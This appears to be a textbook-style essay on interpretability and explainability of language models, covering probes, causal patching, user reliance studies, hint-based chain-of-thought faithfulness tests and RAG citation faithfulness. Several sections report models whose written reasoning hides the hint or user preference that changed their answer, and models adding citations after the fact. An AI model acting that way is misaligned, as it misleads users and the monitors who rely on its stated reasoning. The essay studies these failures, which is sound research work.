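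She then takes 500 rejected applications from women and makes a copy of each with a man's name and matching pronouns. For each pair, she runs the model on both versions and replaces only the part of the woman's activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h + ((w·h′ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

Here h comes from the original CV and h′ from the copy. The patch makes the probe's reading the same as for the man's version and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. Her measure M is the logit for "reject" minus the logit for "invite". The average M falls from 1.20 to 1.18, and all 500 applicants are still rejected.

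A null result like this could also mean that the patch was too weak to change anything. The developer therefore repeats the procedure with a direction for years of experience, using copies of the CVs with longer careers. The average M falls to −0.40 and 310 rejections turn into invitations. Patching at this location can evidently change decisions, even though patching the gender direction doesn't.

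The model may still respond to gender, because it may also hold the information elsewhere. For example, a later attention head could read gender directly from the applicant's name, bypassing the patched activation. The developer can check for this by comparing the decisions on the original CVs with those on the complete copies. If 60 of the 500 copies get invitations, the model responds to gender and the patch was in the wrong place. Suppose instead that none do.

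| Invented result | Purposes it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads gender with 98% accuracy | Scientific understanding; a reason to start a bias investigation | Whether gender affects any decision |
| Patching the probe's direction changes no decision | Scientific understanding; correcting behaviour, since erasing this direction is unlikely to help | Whether gender acts by another route |
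| Changing the name and pronouns changes no decision | Detecting bias | Other signs of gender, other jobs, and applicants the model accepted |

None of these results helps the recruiter, because a decision that ignores gender can still be wrong. They don't help the applicant much either, beyond removing one possible ground for a complaint.

Some purposes require only evidence that the model encodes a property. If a probe reliably detected that the model was concealing its reasons, the safety team could use it as an alarm even if the model never used the direction that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues accept probes for establishing that a property is encoded, comparing layers, checking for sensitive information, suggesting hypotheses and early detection. They warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the property isn't encoded.

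### The same gap in trained models

Researchers have found this gap in small models trained on the Dyck language, which consists of correctly balanced brackets such as "([{}])". The language is a good test because it is clear exactly what a model must compute. At each closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained probes to read how deeply nested each position was. In the harder versions of the task, the probes' readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but erasing the directions the probes used did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced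 it by about 1 point.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys and found that the erased directions help compute where attention goes, so calling them "unused" would be slightly too strong even here. The models had only two layers with one head each, and the task depends on finding a single token, which may make this kind of result more likely.

Evidence from other models supports this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate the features that both a probe and the model use from those that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. A probe's weights don't show which of its features the model also uses.

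A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes could recover little information about the count from those activations. An auditor who fails to find gender with a probe therefore can't conclude that gender has no effect on the model's output.

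### Why a single component can mislead

A developer in a hurry might instead look only at an attention heat map, which shows how much weight one head gives to each word of the CV. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the Dyck language to show why this is risky.

They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences with two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep. The textbook solution is to put each opening bracket on a stack and take the top one off when its closing bracket arrives. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but they typically lacked the attention pattern this solution would suggest, with the second-layer head attending to the top of the stack.

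The patterns also differed from one training run to the next. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between the resulting models' attention weights on the same sequence. The average difference was 2.20 for models with information about token positions and 2.27 for those without it. Patterns generated at random differ by 2.85, so models that solved the same task equally well had attention patterns almost as different as random ones. When Wen and colleagues fixed what the first layer could pass on, the difference fell to 0.24, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the design.

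Even a head that gives every token the same weight can solve the task. Suppose each opening bracket adds a vector to the head's output and its closing bracket adds the exact opposite. After "([]", the contributions of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets remain, the feed-forward block can pick out the deepest one, provided the vectors also encode depth. Models that Wen and colleagues restricted to uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy. Their heat maps are flat and don't show the useful information, which is in the values and the feed-forward block.

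Wen and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that matched brackets must cancel in this way for a two-layer model to be correct on sequences of every length. If each matched pair left a remainder, enough pairs would outweigh the one unmatched bracket that determines the answer. The condition places few limits on where the head attends, so many different attention patterns work.

Inspecting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that, for any weight matrix in a sufficiently large random transformer, one can almost always delete weights to produce two models that compute different functions but share the same version of that matrix. Studying that matrix alone could not distinguish the two models.

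Sharma and colleagues did find the tidy pattern, with about 98% or more of the attention on the matching bracket, in models trained on more kinds of brackets and deeper nesting. This is compatible with the earlier study, which never ruled out such patterns. The later interpretation is convincing because accuracy collapsed when Sharma and colleagues blocked the connection. Wen and colleagues likewise direct their criticism at methods for studying components in isolation, and say it does not contradict work on whole circuits.

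A bright spot on the rejected applicant's first name in a heat map therefore doesn't establish that her name counted against her, and the absence of one doesn't rule it out.

### Published guides to choosing a method

Barez and colleagues offer two guides for choosing a method. One starts from families of methods and lists what each is good for.

| Method family | Strengths | Intended uses | Limitation |
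|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Fast and scalable, with broad coverage | Monitoring, triage, noticing when a new version gets worse | Don't reveal internal computation |
| Input attribution | Scalable, explains individual tokens | Auditing and debugging | Shows which inputs matter but not the mechanism |
| Concept-based methods, including probes | Reveal encoded information, allow targeted interventions | Localisation, auditing, early detection | Correlational unless somebody intervenes |
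| Mechanistic methods, such as circuits and SAEs | Reveal algorithms, allow targeted interventions | Questions that require causal understanding | Need a lot of computation |

"Auditing" appears in two rows, so the word alone isn't enough to choose a method. The fairness auditor has to work out what claim she needs to make and what access she has. If she can only submit CVs, behavioural tests are the obvious choice, although their row doesn't include auditing.

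The other guide starts from safety applications, which makes it closer to a classification by purpose.

| Application | Priorities | Promising methods |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a running model | Scalability, robustness | Probes, automated analysis with SAEs and circuits |
| Auditing a model during evaluation | Finding as many real problems as possible | Behavioural evaluation, probes, automated auditing by language models |
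| Shaping capabilities and behaviour in training | Robust presence or absence of the capability | Training-data attribution and filtering, interventions during training, tracking the model over time |
| Editing wrong or unwanted knowledge | Precision, generalisation | Knowledge editing, concept erasure |
| Steering a running model | Precision, low computing cost | Steering vectors, prompting |
| Checking whether stated reasoning is faithful | Fine-grained analysis | Counterfactual tests, circuit discovery, activation patching |

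The last row of the table covers the safety team's question, and the team could use the first row to set up an alarm. No row covers the applicant's or the recruiter's question, which is reasonable in a guide to safety applications but limits the table's use elsewhere. Barez and colleagues call the methods "promising" because researchers have explored them for these applications, so the table doesn't rank them by measured success.

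They recommend probes for auditing models, but list evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses. The two can be reconciled if auditors treat a probe's warning as a reason to investigate and rely on other evidence to reach a conclusion.

### Five dimensions for judging an explanation

A suitable method can still produce a bad explanation. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging explanations. Most of their measures are based on how much replacing the activations of a set of components S changes the output measure M.

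**Attribution faithfulness** is how closely the importance scores a method assigns match the measured effects. One test is the correlation between the scores and the effects across many inputs. The correlation is lower if the method gives a high score to a component that changes nothing when replaced.

**Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers can replace the real activations with the reconstructed ones and see how much of the model's performance survives:

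loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

L is the model's prediction error, and "ablated" means researchers replaced the activations with uninformative values, such as zeros. If the error is 2.0 for the original model, 6.0 after ablation and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the recovery is 0.9.

**Stability** means that the finding stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase of the input. If rewording a sentence of the CV changes the explanation of the rejection, that explanation is suspect.

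**Causal validity** has three parts. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears without S. In the invented hiring example, the gender direction's necessity is 1 − 1.18/1.20, or about 0.02. Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when only S works normally. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If replacing S shifts M by 0.6 for hiring decisions and by 0.3 and 0.1 for two unrelated tasks, the specificity of S is 0.6.

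**Human interpretability** means that an explanation helps people. Researchers can measure it by comparing how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour, or fix an error, with and without the explanation.

Barez and colleagues say that strong methods should do well on all five. That standard is reasonable for a claim to have found a mechanism, but most decisions need less. The applicant doesn't need a complete account of the model, and an alarm can work even if nobody understands its probe. But the developer should care a great deal about specificity, because it indicates whether her fix will disturb other decisions. Barez and colleagues also concede that testing all five may take too many resources for large studies, and that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis.

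### Three levels of evaluation

Testing the first four dimensions requires no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such tests functionally-grounded, meaning that they use a formal measure, such as how few components an explanation uses, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. They consider these tests most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the measure.

Human-grounded evaluation has people perform simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Lay people can take part, which makes these experiments cheaper and allows more participants.

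Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the hiring system, recruiters would handle actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count the mistakes the recruiters caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This level of evaluation is the most expensive and gives the strongest evidence that an explanation serves its purpose.

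Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help recruiters should test its method with recruiters, or at least with people doing very similar work, while a paper that claims to produce sparser explanations can measure sparsity. The choice of task also matters, because recruiters who can predict what the model will do may still not notice when it is wrong. Such missed errors are a central concern of user studies on reliance.

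Language models now offer a cheap substitute for human participants. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations from several methods, and no method came first on every dimension. Ratings for clarity and actionability were lowest when the model played an end user. These results support choosing a method by its goal, but by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard the ratings are a proxy because they don't come from real end users. For the rejected applicant, a better test would be to give people like her the explanation, ask them to revise the CV, and run the screening model again to see whether it invites them.

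## Explanations meant to build trust

Researchers often justify work on explanations by saying that it will make people trust AI systems. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. Judging explanations only by this kind of trust would favor the most persuasive ones, but the recruiter in the hiring example needs explanations that help her confirm the model's good decisions and overrule its bad ones.

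### Trust, warranted trust and appropriate reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust more strictly. A person trusts a model if she believes that it will keep to some contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever she counts on the model to do, such as judging applicants correctly or ignoring their gender. The contract has to be explicit, because she may trust the model to do one and not the other. Somebody who would lose nothing from a wrong answer isn't trusting the model in this sense.

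Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the recruiter trusts the screening model because its interface looks professional. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent, because she would trust a much worse model just as much if it had the same interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

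This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues also describe how an explanation could create warranted trust. Suppose a model gets half of its yes-or-no decisions right, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, a user can rely on the model for the first group, although its average accuracy hasn't changed.

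Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It describes what people do rather than what they believe. The invented figures below show how an explanation can raise trust while making decisions worse. The recruiter handles 100 applications, and the model is right on 70 of them.

| Recruiter's decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
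|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's output when it is right (70 cases) | 56 | 63 |
| Accepts the model's output when it is wrong (30 cases) | 9 | 21 |
| Accepts the model's output, all cases | 65 | 84 |
| Decides correctly | 77 | 72 |

With explanations, the recruiter accepts 19 more outputs, and she would probably report more trust in the model if surveyed. But 12 of those 19 outputs are wrong, so she makes five fewer correct decisions.

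Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcomes in this way. If a person who is right 60% of the time consults a model that is right 99.999% of the time, she should defer to it. Under the outcome-based definition, her deference is still inappropriate in the one case in 100,000 where the model errs. They would call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the model's. That is better advice for a single decision, when nobody knows the outcome yet. Grading by outcomes still works well in experiments, where researchers know the right answers and can average over many decisions.

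Even relying on a model exactly when it is right doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people using a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose correct answers they always recognise. Working alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the model, the first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and the second 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to aim for complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

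### What users see

Highlighted words are the usual way to display input attribution. The reader still has to work out whether those words justify the conclusion.

A written rationale is a sentence or a few paragraphs supporting an answer, and chatbots give one by default for most questions. It argues that the answer is correct, which is different from describing how the model reached it, and users often miss this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, took its responses as a somewhat faithful account of how the system worked. Three of the better-informed participants strongly disagreed.

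A chain of thought looks more like a record of the process, because the model writes it before the answer. Some products display it and others show only the final answer.

Sources and statements of confidence don't describe the model's reasoning. A source links to outside material that the reader can check, and tracing where a statement came from is a separate purpose in this classification. A statement of confidence, such as "80%", is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers with that label are correct. The recruiter can use it to decide which cases to examine, but not what to look for in them.

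### Experiments with explanations

An explanation that merely persuades people to accept a model's answers will look helpful whenever the model is much more accurate than they are. Early user studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in one study of fake hotel reviews, the model alone scored 87.0%, compared with 51.1% for people working alone and 74.6% for people with its help. People would have done better by accepting all its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found the same pattern in the other studies it examined.

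Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models had similar accuracy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The models, which predate today's chatbots and only chose among fixed answers, were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw just the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. Participants earned more for correct answers, so following bad advice reduced their pay.

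On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks.

The average combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% even when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes.

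The researchers also tried explaining the runner-up answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts the model's answer must still find the right one herself.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text from modern chatbots. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the responses were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three clickable sources, in every combination. The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-4o and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI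 search engine.

| Response contains | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers. When participants saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.

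Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 27.6% if there was. Sources without explanations worked better, since they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

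Still, explanations did not reduce overall accuracy here, unlike in the invented hiring figures. Whether they help depends on how often the model is right. If people responded at the same rates to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 69% of the time with sources alone and about 74% with sources and an explanation. Both figures are far below the 90% they would get by always agreeing. In practice, people would probably learn to agree more with a better assistant, so this calculation only shows why a design that suits an unreliable model can be wrong for a reliable one.

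Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The explanation for the question about Brazil defended "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million, roughly half of the continent's population of about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. If newer models write more consistent text, readers will have fewer contradictions to alert them to wrong answers.

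People have to open a source to check an answer against it, and 189 of the 308 participants in this experiment never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people clicked. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

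By the stricter definition, the experiment measured reliance rather than trust. Participants received $3.75 whatever they answered, so they risked very little by believing Theta. Doctors or recruiters might check more carefully because more depends on their decisions, or less carefully because they are busy.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In their main example, a model reports that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or accept the answer on faith. If the model also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the correct routes and spend her effort on the mazes where the model failed. The user and model together could therefore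 do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than she is.

What an explanation lets people check matters more than its form. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from a highlighted sentence of praise, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. The explanation allowed verification in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance. It did not allow verification in the other 24, and only three of those showed complementary performance. In those three, people also achieved it when shown only the model's recommendation and confidence.

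This split is almost suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, so "allows verification" could become another name for "worked". Predictions made in advance would be more convincing, and they offer one. If the task is to find the closest of a maze's three exits, they predict that drawing the shortest route to the recommended exit alone won't help, because the user can't compare it with the others. They predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three will help.

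An explanation can also expose a mistake even if it doesn't help anyone verify the answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, because models often give wrong answers for plausible reasons. A model can also give a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, which might lead the doctor to reject it.

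Theta's sources fit the argument less well, because most people didn't use them to check the answers, even though they could have. Fok and Weld can reply that it matters how much effort checking takes. Checking an answer against a long web page takes much more effort than checking a line drawn through a maze, so quoting the relevant sentence next to the answer might work better than a bare link. That reply is reasonable, but it means that designers have to measure whether people check answers, rather than assume that they will because they can.

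Many decisions depend on predictions that can't be verified at the time, however good the explanation. A recruiter can check a model's claim that a CV lists no experience of managing staff, but not its prediction that the applicant would be a poor supervisor. For such predictions, the model's record on similar cases is probably better evidence than any explanation of its reasoning.

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A separate program could draw the route through the maze after the model had answered, and the route would prove the answer just as well. This argument is persuasive for mazes, but when people can't check an answer directly, they tend to judge the reasoning instead, so it matters a great deal whether that reasoning produced the answer.

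### The hint-based test of written reasoning

The most common way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to give the model a known reason to change its answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. The version in Young (2026), *Lie to Me*, works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say C. Ask the question again with a hint that points to C, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
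3. Keep the case only if the model now answers C. The hint is the only thing that changed, so it very probably caused the switch.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run. It passes if it acknowledges that the answer depends on the hint, and fails if it argues for C without doing so.

faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because there is no evidence that the hint affected them.

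Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, which shifted models' answers without appearing in the written explanations. Those models lacked the long reasoning training of later ones. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

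Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. It did so 35.5% of the time when the prompt claimed that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion, and 79.4% when the answer had supposedly been taken from a database without authorisation. This is a problem for ordinary users, who are much more likely to mention an opinion than to supply an answer taken without authorisation.

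The higher average does not prove that models have become more honest since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test, up from 39%. The score also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Such methods can differ because deciding whether an answer depended on a professor's opinion takes more judgement than detecting a mention of the professor.

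Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found similar results in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A company that shows users a neat summary instead of the reasoning may therefore be removing the most useful part of the explanation.

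### Omission or unfaithfulness?

Reasoning that fails the test may not be false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of what happened in a transformer, and the hint may be one of the omissions.

They tested this on three small models, whose reasoning failed the hint test in at least 80% of cases. They replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. They also sampled many responses to the same question. With the professor hint, one model, Gemma 3 4B, had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below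 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints placed in metadata or visual markers.

These results do show that a failure to mention the hint doesn't mean the reasoning played no part in the answer. They are less reassuring for a user who reads only one explanation. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but the one explanation the user reads would still omit the decisive reason about seven times out of eight. Such an omission can mislead the user as much as a false statement.

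Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, examined a more realistic kind of influence. For example, an assistant that can read a user's emails may infer her political views and adjust its advice to match. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with signs of the user's preference. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Some stated the preference directly, and others were raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

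To pass, a model's reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention it. All 15 models passed less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it than when it was explicit. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The wording was the same in both places, so it can't explain this gap.

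The size of the problem for users depends on two rates:

unacknowledged influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision to do so in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without a recorded decision. This doesn't prove that the preference caused each of those answers, but Gema and colleagues reduced that uncertainty by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between following the preference and recording the decision, which also matters for safety monitors that read such reasoning.

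*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave for their answers to the same question under two conditions. When a model gave opposite answers, the two pieces of reasoning were about 96% as similar as those for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. A reader can't learn much about why a model chose "yes" if it would have given almost the same reasoning for "no". This evidence is only suggestive, because a measure of overall similarity can miss a change in one crucial sentence.

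Training can make reasoning more candid. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method for this purpose, with an example in which seven models abandon the correct next number in a sequence, 1, for a hinted answer, 0. The model trained with the new method writes that the next number should be 0 to match the answer provided. Its answer is also wrong, but a reader can see from the explanation that she should ignore it. A faithful explanation can therefore support appropriate reliance without making the model more accurate.

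### Grounds for contesting a decision

The recruiter has to decide whether to accept the model's output. Once the company has acted on that output, the rejected applicant needs to know enough about the decision to show that it was mistaken or unlawful. An explanation that satisfies her could harm her if it persuades her not to challenge a bad decision.

European law addresses this need. Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the "right to explanation" to a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A recital is part of a law's preamble and does not create a right by itself. Article 86 of the 2024 EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that screen job applications. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider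 that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so an applicant should check the current text before relying on that date.

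The company can describe the system's role without any interpretability method. It has to state whether the recruiter saw the CV or only the model's output, and whether she could overrule that output. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain. The model's own written reason would be easy to forward and easy to read, but the hint-based tests give good grounds to doubt that it is complete.

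Counterfactual tests are probably the best option. If the model's stated reason is a lack of supervisory experience, the company can add two years of it to the CV and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it now invites her, the company has evidence for that reason, and she can repeat the test and challenge the result. The company should run each version several times, since a language model's answers can vary. It should also report other changes that reverse the decision, so that it can't disclose only the least embarrassing one. Whether a court would accept this as "clear and meaningful" is a legal question, separate from how faithful the explanation is.

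Some researchers think that the difficulty lies in using a chatbot for such decisions at all. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic first uses a simple score:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

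Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient qualifies with a score of at least 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 and doesn't qualify. If a test then shows raised troponin, a protein that enters the blood when the heart is damaged, her score rises to 2.5 and she qualifies. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can point to the entry or weight they think is wrong.

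The clinic then switches to a chatbot, and a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. It can produce a plausible reason for any recommendation, but it doesn't give staff a fixed rule they can check.

This is a scripted example, not an experiment, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the chatbot. Staff could change the troponin result and resubmit the case, which would give better evidence than asking the chatbot to predict its own behaviour. A simple score may also be less accurate than a language model. But Pafla and colleagues are right that one repeated run doesn't establish a stable rule, and anyone contesting a decision needs to know which rule the organisation will stand by.

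The two approaches can be combined. The hiring company could have the language model extract a few facts from each CV, such as years of supervisory experience, and then apply a published score to them. The model might still misread a CV, but the applicant could see the wrong entry and ask the company to correct it.

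## Verifying what a model says and where it came from

If a screening model misreads a CV, anyone who has the CV can correct the error. A chatbot's statements are often harder to check, because the reader may not know which document to look in, or whether the model used one at all. A link helps only readers who open it, and most participants in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta never opened one.

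### Four questions about one statement

Someone who wants to verify a statement may be asking any of four questions:

- Is the statement true?
- Does the cited source support it?
- Did the model use that source to produce it?
- Which training data lie behind it?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which the answers differ. A user asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both.

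The answer is true, and document 1 supports it but document 2 doesn't. The model may have used neither document, since it almost certainly learned this fact in training and could have added the citations afterwards, choosing passages that mention Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In that case the answer comes from training data, probably from thousands of pages, none of which the model cites.

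If a model copies a mistake from a web page and cites the page, its statement is false even though the source supports it and the model used the source.

### Citations that are correct but not faithful

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most tests of their citations check only correctness, which Wallat and colleagues define as whether the cited document supports the statement. They call a citation faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

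Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered real users' questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The bare phrase isn't evidence for anything, so a model that chose citations for their content should ignore it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from outside the search results, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

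These figures have no baseline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and subtracted one:

attributable rate = share citing the document with the planted words − share citing it without them

The baseline matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Researchers chose these documents because they had a citation, so the citation rate without the planted words is 100%. With the planted words, 79% to 90% of new answers cite the document at least once, which would look alarming without that baseline.

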